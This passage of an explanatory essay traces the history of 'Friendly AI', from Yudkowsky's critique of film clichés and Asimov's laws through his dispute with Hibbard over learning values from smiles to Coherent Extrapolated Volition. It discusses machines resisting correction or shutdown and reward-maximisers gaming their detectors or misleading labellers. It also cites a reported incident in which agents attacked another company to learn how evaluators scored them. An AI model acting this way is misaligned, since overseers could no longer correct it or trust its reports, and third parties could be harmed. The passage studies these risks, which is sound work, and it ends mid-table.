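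Yudkowsky also compiled a list of film clichés about AI. In these films, a good AI that turns evil instantly acquires every negative human emotion. An AI that shows no reaction to thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator. An AI's "Awful Realization" happens slowly enough for the audience to watch. An AI can disastrously misinterpret its orders but never needs help understanding spoken English.

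He ended the list with two clichés that he considered fairly realistic. One was that a spaceship's computer can beat any member of the crew at chess. The other was that a newborn AI can take over the world's computer network in five minutes, since humans are bad at network security. So he objected to films giving an AI a human personality, but he did not think they exaggerated how powerful it could be.

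### Commands imposed on a resisting mind

If an AI naturally wants to rebel, safety means restraining it. *What is Friendly AI?* points out that writers like this arrangement because they have a story when the restraints break. It describes the central question in fiction as how humanity can deal with a mind that already has a particular nature. Friendly AI was about how to build that nature.

Yudkowsky traced the fictional version to tales about wishes. In one kind, the servant understands the order and twists it out of spite, like the djinn who grants a wish for renewed youth by turning the wisher into a baby. In the other, the servant means no harm but doesn't understand what its master wanted. His examples, taken from the novelist Terry Pratchett, were golems that dig ditches ten miles long or polish dishes until paper-thin.

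People who read such tales try to word the wish more carefully. Yudkowsky complained that far too much of the non-technical debate about AI consisted of elaborate wishes with endless special clauses, followed by somebody asking, "But what if the AI misinterprets that?" He observed that a person who decides to cross the street does not worry about misinterpreting this as a decision to pave it over, because the decision is their own and they know what it is for. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would likewise generate the right wishes itself, because it shared its makers' reasons for them.

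Yudkowsky thought that forcing good behaviour on an AI would soon become unmanageable, a problem he called the "Adversarial Swamp". If programmers add a rule that the rest of the AI's mind treats as a mistake, they need another rule to stop the AI removing it, and more rules to interrupt the AI whenever it finds a new way to reason around the first. Every gain in the AI's intelligence then becomes a threat to the programmers.

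He still supported safeguards. A burst of radiation might flip a bit in the computer's memory and corrupt the AI's goals, and the AI has as much reason as its makers to want protection against that. A Friendly AI should therefore help build the safeguards. He also did not think that an AI's lack of resistance meant programmers could give it any goals they liked and do nothing further.

The films are partly right, because a capable machine with a mistaken goal, like the green-car AI, would resist correction. Yudkowsky answered that in such a case "you've already lost", so programmers should focus on an earlier stage. That is sensible advice if they can tell at that stage whether they have succeeded. If they can't, even imperfect outside restraint may be worth having.

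### Asimov's Three Laws

Many people believed that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had already solved the problem with his Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which takes precedence over the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm.

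Asimov invented his laws of robotics to drive his plots, though they sound like a specification. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, published by Brookings, points out that his stories are almost always about robots that follow the laws and still go astray. People who offer the laws as a solution are therefore relying on stories that mostly show them failing.

Yudkowsky compared controlling an AI with Asimov's laws to building a starship with the "warp drive" from *Star Trek*. His technical objection was that an AI's decisions come from its thoughts, which a programmer cannot dictate by writing down a law. Even if the laws were feasible, he considered them exactly the wrong approach, because they are meant to control an unFriendly will and he wanted to create a Friendly one.

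He admitted that a rule against ever killing a human has a strong instinctive appeal, since any exception might become a loophole. But he also asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with full understanding. The First Law would give a robot doctor no clear answer, because the injection kills a human being, but doing nothing leaves the patient suffering, which could count as letting a human come to harm. To choose, the robot must already know what "harm" means and why it matters, because the law doesn't explain either.

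In 2004, the Singularity Institute tried to correct the belief in public. 20th Century Fox was about to release *I, Robot*, a thriller loosely based on Asimov's stories, and the institute planned a website to go with it. In its appeal for help that May, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the institute acknowledged that Asimov himself had often explored the laws' failures. It wanted to continue his "tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws".

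*Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) presented the site on 15 July, the day before the film opened. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, promised articles, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list, and called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people". The institute blamed Hollywood for misleading the public, but it was now relying on a Hollywood film to attract an audience. Journalists relied on the film too. Salon's *Mean machines* (2004), published two weeks later, used it to raise the question of what it would take to stop robots from hurting people.

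Emerson's announcement uses the terms "moral AI" and "humane AI", never "Friendly AI". He gave no reason, but a press release has little room to explain a technical term that looks like an ordinary word.

People who respond to the phrase "Friendly AI" by saying that Asimov solved the problem understand it better than people who take "friendly" to mean polite and say their phones already are. They see that a powerful machine needs the right principles, and are wrong only in thinking that someone has found them. A different name would probably not change their minds. They need a reason to think that Asimov's laws don't work, and his own stories provide many.

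### The likeable robot

Fiction includes agreeable machines as well as murderous ones. The most familiar intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a plump, friendly blue robot cat. Fox's advertising for *I, Robot* included a website for a fictional product, the Nestor Class 5, a six-foot domestic assistant that could do anything from washing dishes to managing its owner's finances. Someone who had seen such machines could easily think that the aim of "Friendly AI" was to build one.

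In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered the complaint that an AI with no selfishness would be boring and no fun to be around. "So what?" he replied. He thought the first task was to produce AIs that could see humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence, and "the friends and drinking companions" could come later. He expected people to have AI friends one day and looked forward to it, but this cheerful reading of "Friendly AI" was not the problem he was working on.

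In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy, John Connor, and gradually comes to behave like a human being. In the version shown in cinemas, this seems to happen simply because it spends time with people. Yudkowsky noted that about twenty minutes of cut footage explain the change better. In those scenes, Connor takes out the robot's chip, flips a switch that lets it learn, and then tells it to pick up human behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the shorter film had more emotional impact, but in the longer one he could see a machine changing itself according to instructions.

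Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI would have humanity's good qualities, just as he warned against assuming that it would have the bad ones. In his view, being around good people would not improve a machine that was not disposed to learn from them. If machines picked up kindness from the people around them, raising them in good company would be enough, and nobody would need a theory of Friendly AI.

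### Waiting for the machine to wake up

In many films the trouble starts when the machine becomes aware of itself and develops wishes of its own. A viewer might reasonably conclude that only conscious computers are worth worrying about. If he also believes that computers can never be conscious, he may see no reason to worry about any of them.

The technical argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since the pedestrians are in the same danger whether or not the traffic controller feels anything. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) begins with five key points about superintelligent AI, none of which mentions consciousness or hatred. They include the claims that such an AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

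The early texts treat self-awareness as an advantage because it helps an AI to find its mistakes, whereas in the films it is the moment when the danger begins. *What is Friendly AI?* observes that a toaster does not know that it is a toaster, and will burn bread as readily as make toast. An advanced AI, by contrast, could have complete access to its own source code. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI might notice and remove a prejudice that its programmers had unknowingly built in. Self-awareness in this sense is a matter of engineering, meaning that a system can inspect its own workings and knows what they are for.

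Readers could understandably miss this, because the same texts distinguish "tools" from "true minds", and Yudkowsky wrote of creating "a living, Friendly will". People naturally imagine that a living will has feelings, and he would have been easier to understand if he had said more often that it need not.

### Films as evidence

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published on 16 October 2007, is Yudkowsky's fullest attack on reasoning from films. He reported that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response more than half the time was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. This is the best testimony there is about how the subject sounded to newcomers, though it is his impression rather than a count.

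Yudkowsky began with how writers choose their plots. Bostrom had remarked that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, although this may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win. A story also has to settle every detail. To show how an honest forecast would read as fiction, Yudkowsky wrote a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability.

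His main argument was that it takes a lot of evidence to single out one possibility from a great many. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of an idea. Suppose that a future like *The Matrix* is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures, which is roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. After 98 bits of evidence for it, the odds are still 4 to 1 against. Another seven bits make them 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make this future worth considering, and someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" is considering it without that evidence.

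Yudkowsky thought viewers treat the story of the Terminator films rather like something that happened on another planet and might or might not happen here. He did not claim that they believe it literally, and noted that they did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He caught himself treating fiction the same way. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character did not exist.

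*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post published three months later, quotes a reader, Jim Fehlinger, who called this dismissal of science fiction the "latest gambit" of hard-core futurists. The complaint is partly fair, because the literature of Friendly AI is full of invented stories, such as those of the paperclip machine and the AI that paints cars green. Yudkowsky even recommended novels to his readers, including Pratchett's.

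The best defence of those stories is that they illustrate arguments people can check without them. Anyone who doubts that a machine would protect a goal of making paperclips can examine the reasoning, even though the machine is imaginary. A person who says "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" has offered no reasoning to examine. But the same defence applies to a film-goer who goes on to explain why a real computer might do what Skynet did.

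### Surveys of what people believe

Yudkowsky was describing people he had happened to talk to. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, consulted more widely. In 2017 and 2018, it and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held four workshops with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars and journalists. The Royal Society's report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, says that many British news outlets use a picture of the Terminator when they discuss AI safety. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

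The report gives three reasons for the choice. Conflict makes an engaging story, film-makers need physical bodies to show on screen, and journalists in a hurry use images that readers will recognise. But these conclusions came from a discussion among experts, who could describe what the public saw better than what it believed.

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and weighted the answers to represent the population. Of the 622 who explained what AI was in their own words, 25% mentioned robots. The survey also presented eight possible futures in random order and asked people whether they had heard of each, how they felt about it and whether they thought it likely.

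One of these, which the researchers called "Uprising", is the closest to the Terminator story. Of the people asked, 44% had heard of it, 45% were concerned about it and only 7% were excited. About 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. But the sentence they read was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention an uprising or any hostility. Someone who had read Bostrom and worried about indifferent machines would have agreed with it as readily as someone who feared Skynet, so the results don't distinguish between the two.

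Another of the eight was that AI might become "the perfect friend", always ready to listen. The researchers meant this as a hope, but 30% of respondents were concerned about it and 11% were excited. This suggests that many British people would not have wanted "Friendly AI" if they had taken it to mean a companion.

There is little evidence that films caused any of these beliefs. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*, and Cave and colleagues considered the numbers too small to support a conclusion. People can absorb an idea from a film without mentioning it, but another result also weakens the case for a simple link between films and beliefs. British tabloids often put a picture of a Terminator next to even harmless news about AI, so the researchers were surprised to find that people with less education and lower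 incomes were less likely to have heard of "Uprising" (39%) than better-off people (47%).

Researchers writing for Good Authority came closer to testing the effect of fiction in an experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked participants which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Images of killer robots affected opinion only among people already steeped in science fiction. This suggests that a picture of the Terminator at the top of an article has little effect on most readers' opinions. However, people choose which films to watch, so the science fiction enthusiasts may have differed from everyone else in other ways.

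The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Respondents saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as Americans had in a similar survey in 2022. This suggests that most people don't take their opinion of AI straight from *The Terminator*, though by 2025 many of them had used a chatbot and could draw on that experience instead.

### Whether the Terminator helps

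Some people think fiction does more good than harm. An article in The Conversation (2026) argues that films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* supply a shorthand that makes the warnings of people like Bostrom resonate with the public. Without them, a speaker would first have to persuade the audience that a machine could be dangerous at all. The Royal Society report also suggests that researchers use well-known stories to attract interest, and then explain what is implausible about them. The Singularity Institute had tried this with *I, Robot* fourteen years earlier.

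Critics of the Terminator object to it for different reasons. The Royal Society report warns that implausible humanoid robots could distract people from present problems such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. On this view, the films make people worry too much about superhuman machines. Yudkowsky wanted people to worry a great deal about such machines, but objected that the films taught them to worry "about exactly the wrong things".

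Skynet is also a better example than its reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2*, it attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off, which is close to the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay in existence. Yudkowsky seems to have partly noticed this. He used Skynet in one book as an example of an "Evil Hollywood AI", but wrote in an appendix to that book that the enemy machines in the Terminator films don't have enough personality to qualify.

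A newcomer can learn from the film that a capable machine might resist its makers, and that the makers might lose. The film is much less helpful on what to do about this, since the heroes' solution is to fight. It also makes the word "friendly" easier to misunderstand. Someone who pictures a dangerous AI as a Terminator will probably take a friendly AI to be the opposite, a robot that is fond of people, like the one in *Terminator 2*.

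## The dispute with Bill Hibbard: can an AI learn what is good from human smiles?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed with Yudkowsky that machines would one day be far more intelligent than people, that somebody would have to choose the machines' values, and that Asimov's laws wouldn't work. But Hibbard thought a machine could learn the right values from people's faces and voices, while Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence built this way would destroy the world.

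Hibbard published his proposal, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), as a column in *Computer Graphics*. He objected to restraining machines with laws because laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. His alternative started from how animals learn. An animal repeats what brings it food and avoids what brings it pain, so anything that learns needs some values to learn by. Hibbard wanted machines to learn by valuing human happiness.

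In Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first train relatively simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into a much more capable machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to favour actions that raise its score. The machine would also learn to predict people's happiness, so that it could work for their future as well as their present. Hibbard called the resulting motive unconditional love for all humans.

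Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness would have a reason to kill unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 8 out of 10 and a tenth has a happiness of 2, the average is 7.4, but it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies and only the survivors are counted. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother who gives most attention to the child who needs it. In 2006, he suggested counting the dead at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the tenth person's death lowers the average to 7.2, so the machine has a reason to keep her alive.

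He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any interests of its own. People would understand the machine's thoughts about as well as pets understand human thoughts, so they could never resolve a conflict between its interests and their own.

### Who would choose the values

Hibbard's first complaint against the Singularity Institute, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), was that it neglected politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable. He relied on the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard expected voters to support laws requiring intelligent machines to love everyone, much as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

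Hibbard replied that the AIs' owners, rather than the researchers, would choose their values. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations, which would make them value profit, and by governments, which would make them value political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement and a government agency with the power to monitor AI development could force those owners to protect everyone else.

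His next two complaints followed from this. The institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so a wealthy owner could define them to suit itself. The 2001 definition of Friendliness required an AI that already knew most of humanity well enough to separate what people share from what is peculiar to each. Only a superintelligence could do that, so the programmers would have to decide what values guided the AI until then. Hibbard's last complaint was that the institute based its analysis on reasoning about probabilities, when intelligence also needs sensory experience and reinforcement learning.

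The complaint about the early stages was partly unfair, since Yudkowsky's design told the AI to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what is Friendly. But that design doesn't help if the programmers' employer tells them what to say. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard accepted that Yudkowsky's newer theory no longer depended on the undefined words, but he still thought it discounted politics.

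Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested during the 2003 discussion that much of the disagreement depended on how quickly machines would pass human intelligence. Yudkowsky's later writing supports this, since he accepted that legislation might be enough if AIs developed slowly and one bad project couldn't cause a global catastrophe. If the first AI to improve itself rapidly could decide the future alone, a law that most developers obeyed would not be enough.

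### A trillion tiny smiles

Yudkowsky objected to the proposal itself in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether a system trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it would, a superintelligence that took its values from this system might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. In 2004, Yudkowsky had already imagined an AI, trained to make humans smile, that covers the solar system with molecular smileys.

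An example with invented figures shows why a machine might make the pictures instead of making people happy. Suppose it scores one point for every smile it detects. If all eight billion people on Earth smiled at once, it would score 8 billion, and treating them better could not raise that. Now suppose the machine can make pictures of smiles one micrometre across, and its detector counts them too. A cubic centimetre has room for a trillion of these, with 10,000 along each edge. Filling it would score 125 times as much as making everyone on Earth smile.

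If everybody on Earth frowned at the block, and each frown took a point off the machine's score, the score would still be 992 billion. Averaging would not help either, because more than 99% of the faces the machine detected would be smiling.

The calculation fails if the detector rejects the pictures or if the machine can't make them. Yudkowsky thought the machine would be unable to make them only at first, and that this would mislead the programmers. An immature AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Nobody would have a reason to teach it that microscopic smileys don't count, and by the time it could make them, it might be able to resist correction.

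Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army to show how a detector could go wrong unnoticed. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs without error, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The original photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

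He called this kind of mistake a technical failure, meaning that an AI doesn't work the way its makers think it does. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, which would help nobody even if it succeeded. His example was an AI programmed to introduce communism by people who expect it to make everyone happier. If they are wrong, the AI will still introduce communism, because they gave it that goal rather than the goal of making people happier.

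Hibbard's plan could conceivably fail in either way. The smileys would be a technical failure. But if the detector worked perfectly and the machine gave everybody a drug that kept them grinning all day, it would be doing what its makers had specified, and the mistake would be theirs. Hibbard's answer was that the machine should value lasting satisfaction with life, which he distinguished from drugged ecstasy. Yudkowsky admitted that the border between the two kinds of failure was thin.

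### The correspondence of June 2006

When Yudkowsky circulated the draft and asked for corrections, Hibbard replied on 5 June with three complaints. He said he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's, so their failure was irrelevant to his proposal. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which tiny smileys would "certainly not" fool. Finally, he no longer wanted the recogniser to stay permanently unchanged. In a 2004 paper he had proposed a machine with two layers of learning. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by whether people agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, guided by the happiness the first recognised.

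Yudkowsky answered the next day. He explained that the book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, and that most people who held such views had expressed them only in conversation or email. Hibbard had published his in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal, although Hibbard described the article as a column in its text. Yudkowsky said the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from labelled examples, which Hibbard could not avoid by promising a different algorithm. He offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response.

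Yudkowsky was equally unimpressed by the new design. If the machine learned what happiness was from people's agreement, it might count microscopic loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing.

On 7 June, Hibbard withdrew the idea of permanently fixed recognition, but kept reinforcement learning and still wanted long-term human happiness to be the basic value. He asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning led to a failure of intelligence or could produce intelligence that failed to be friendly. He thought a system that mistook a smiley for a human being was stupid.

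Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he meant a failure of friendliness, and that Hibbard was confusing the ability to tell images apart with the ability to categorise them. Any computer can tell a human smile from a smiley, because their pixels differ, but it may not put them into different categories. Yudkowsky imagined an AI trained on three human smiles, labelled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled bad. Later it comes across some smileys. "Only human smiles are good" fits all fifteen examples, and so does "human smiles and smileys are good". The new pictures don't show which rule the programmers had in mind, and even a computer the size of a planet could not work it out from them.

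Hibbard answered three days later that people constantly rely on shared categories and agree almost unanimously about what a human being is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine, if rewarded for classifying things as people do, would learn to do so. He had written that the machine should "recognize" people as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky preferred to say that it should classify them in the same way humans do, and Hibbard agreed that this was better. The change removed an ambiguity but did not narrow their disagreement.

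Hibbard's answer deals with the fifteen pictures, because people who are still supplying labels can mark a smiley as bad when one turns up. But it is less convincing once the machine can influence those people. The part that chooses actions gets more reward if the part that recognises happiness becomes easier to satisfy, so it may have a reason to mislead the people doing the labelling, or to act before they can object.

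In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard publicly accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He said the smiley story required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face. Whether these assumptions conflict depends on the design. In the 2001 version, engineers train the recogniser first and then freeze it, so it could stay crude while the rest of the machine became highly intelligent. Hibbard's objection is stronger if the story is about the 2004 version, in which the recogniser keeps learning.

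The published chapter kept the 2001 quotation, with a footnote that linked to both men's arguments and mentioned the newer design. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in his own early work, *Creating Friendly AI*, that he would still call correct.

They also wanted different levels of assurance. Hibbard didn't believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought that making it "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. Yudkowsky hoped for something closer to the mathematical proofs that engineers use to check computer chips. Neither changed his position later. Yudkowsky opened a blog post, *Magical Categories*, with the same passage from 2001. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard called such doubts about machines learning human values "overly pessimistic", arguing that people who are close for a long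 time learn one another's values well.

### Would a clever machine know better?

Richard Loosemore, who taught at Wells College in New York State, developed a similar objection into a general attack on stories in which people program an AI to be friendly and it harms them anyway. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, refers to a machine that pursues human happiness by putting everybody on a drip. He found such stories "logically incoherent" because they require a machine that can outwit the human race and yet believes it is making people happy when every one of them is telling it to stop.

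Yudkowsky's chapter already contained a reply to this. The AI is its code, so it does not receive the code as instructions that it can reject if they seem wrong. A machine may fully understand that its makers wanted happy people and still choose the action that leads to the most detected smiles, if that is how its code chooses actions. Hibbard's lawyer is a human example, since she may know exactly what the legislators intended and still use that knowledge to find the loophole.

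The reply works best if Loosemore's machine only has to know what people meant. But Loosemore also predicted that the machine would notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself to become more stable, and probably safer. This would require code that compares the machine's goal with what its makers intended and changes the goal when the two differ. Such code would be a working version of "Do What I Mean", an instruction that programmers joke about. Yudkowsky described building one as a major technical challenge of Friendly AI, though he didn't say it was impossible.

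Loosemore could answer that his critics are imagining a goal unaffected by everything else the machine knows, and that nobody has to build an AI like that. This is a fair point about design, but the argument is then about how to connect an AI's knowledge of human intentions to its choices, and much of *Creating Friendly AI* was an attempt to do that.

Today's language models have settled part of the dispute. If asked whether Hibbard had a jar of microscopic smileys in mind, a model will answer no and explain why. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains far more information about what people mean than fifteen labelled pictures do. Hibbard was right that a machine could learn the human consensus on such matters, and a powerful AI that is confused about what counts as a person now seems an unlikely danger.

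It is less clear that a system will act on what it understands. The agents in METR's August 2026 investigation could presumably have explained that nobody wanted them to attack another company to learn how evaluators scored them. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it suggests that a system can understand people's intentions and still give more weight to its score. A model's good understanding today also doesn't guarantee that a much more capable one would behave well in situations its training never covered.

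### What the capital letter was for

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky explained that "Friendly AI" could mean either a body of technique or its product, "an AI created with specified motivations". He capitalised "Friendly" in both uses to avoid confusion with the intuitive sense of the word.

The capital letter does little to prevent confusion, because people can't hear it in speech. Yudkowsky didn't always use it, even when discussing the technical problem. Earlier in the chapter he warned about researchers who wrongly expect their program to be "friendly". He also described the aim, in "more colloquial terms", as knowing how to build "a nice AI". Hibbard usually wrote "friendliness" without a capital, and in one of the June emails he promised that a fairer chapter would make his response "more friendly". The two men had argued about the subject for years and had no trouble following each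 other, but a newcomer would have found it harder.

The everyday sense of "friendly" is particularly unhelpful for describing an AI that harms people without ill will. Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that such a machine would have another use for the atoms in their bodies. The makers of the smiley machine might even call its motive love, but it could still use those atoms as material for its pictures.

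Yudkowsky reported that people often declared Friendly AI impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. They were picturing a restraint on a machine with contrary goals, as in films. He called the mistake the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because it would also need a motive to bake them. Likewise, an AI that can change its goals still needs a motive to do so.

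This answers the objection about deliberate changes but not the possibility that the AI will change its goals by accident. Yudkowsky suggested that one way for an AI to keep its goals stable might be to prove each change safe before making it, but he did not explore the idea in detail. Engineers already did something similar for chips with 155 million transistors. People guided the search for a proof, and a simple program checked every step. But an engineer verifying a chip has an exact description of what the chip should do, whereas Hibbard and Yudkowsky could not agree on how to give a machine an adequate description of human happiness.

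## How one phrase came to carry several definitions, 2004 to 2012

Two years before he argued with Hibbard about smiles, Yudkowsky had concluded that an AI's makers shouldn't try to write down what is good for people. His paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that the AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on that. This explained what he thought a Friendly AI should do, but it also gave the phrase another possible meaning. By 2012, none of the people who had discussed the subject for years took "Friendly AI" to mean a pleasant robot, but they were using the phrase in at least six ways.

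### What people would want if they knew more

The proposal starts from the difference between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. His decision is for box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

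The AI would first extrapolate each person's volition by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count it as part of his volition. The AI would also predict what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", because they form many of their wishes around other people.

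These predictions could go wrong, and Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust them. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, such as wanting a banana only until he gets one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to his present self.

Next, the AI would look for wishes that agree. Yudkowsky did not want a simple vote, and said that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but this could happen if, for example, 60 people in a hundred wanted something with a strength of 1 and 10 opposed it with a strength of 7. The opposition would then win by 70 to 60.

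The AI would then act only where it found enough agreement, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, a young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

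Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He decided that the rules about how much agreement an action needs might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He left the rules in the text but now regarded them as ones humanity might choose later. The purpose of the first attempt was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want".

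Yudkowsky tested the idea by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side would take advice to adopt the other's values, but each might advise the other to consult everyone, as they would be if they knew more. This went further towards answering Leitl's old complaint that "Friendly" meant friendly by Yudkowsky's standards.

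Christian Rovner, who had sent in questions, was uncomfortable that a majority could override an individual's rights. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the judge said yes to the selfish majority, the AI would have carried out the proposal correctly, but the excluded 20% would hardly consider the outcome beneficial.

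### The goal and the means of giving it to a machine

The document opens with a "misleading terminology alert" about the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", but not about "Friendly". Yudkowsky thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate, meaning something that steers the world very effectively towards a particular result. This alternative would have discouraged people from imagining a humanlike mind, though the word "Friendly" might still have suggested one.

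He also separated two things that the phrase had covered: "Friendliness is the end; FAI [Friendly AI] theory is the means." The end is much easier to explain than the means, just as it is easier to explain why someone wants to fly to London than how a Boeing 747 works. Extrapolated volition concerned the end, and the document contains almost nothing about the means.

Yudkowsky divided the task into three problems. The first was keeping a well-specified goal intact while an AI rewrites itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. The second, choosing something nice for the AI to do, was harder. The third and hardest was designing a framework for the goal that didn't automatically wipe out humanity, as a goal of making people smile might. A team could therefore solve the second problem, which extrapolated volition addresses, and still kill everyone.

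He expected people to argue about the goal anyway, because that was more fun. The new theory was less vague than the old one, which he called an "unfortunate disadvantage" because it gave them more to argue about. On SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, he introduced a charge for speculating about what humanity's extrapolated volition would want, though pointing out problems with the theory remained free. A $10 donation to the Singularity Institute bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass that lasted until the singularity.

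### Six definitions

In May 2012, ChrisHallquist asked members of LessWrong, a discussion site where many followed Yudkowsky's work, to stop using the phrase for a while. In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012), ChrisHallquist borrowed the method from the party game Taboo, in which players describe a thing without saying its name. Writers who avoided the phrase would have to explain what they meant by it.

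Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had prompted the request by telling the AI researcher Pei Wang that Friendly AI might be "incoherent and impossible". But the institute's own introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, defined it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans. ChrisHallquist could not believe Muehlhauser meant that the idea of a beneficial AI might be incoherent.

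He looked for other definitions and found one in Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, another in Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's paper *Thinking inside the box*, and a third in a paper by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon. In the comments, Kaj Sotala added quotations from writers who had used the phrase for Yudkowsky's own plan. In one, taken from an essay, Goertzel (2002) described Friendly AI as "one particular approach" to giving machines morals. The table applies each definition to a harmless machine that only answers questions.

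| A Friendly AI is an AI... | Source | Does the harmless question-answerer qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| whose actions benefit people on the whole | *What is Friendly AI?* | Yes, if its answers help them |
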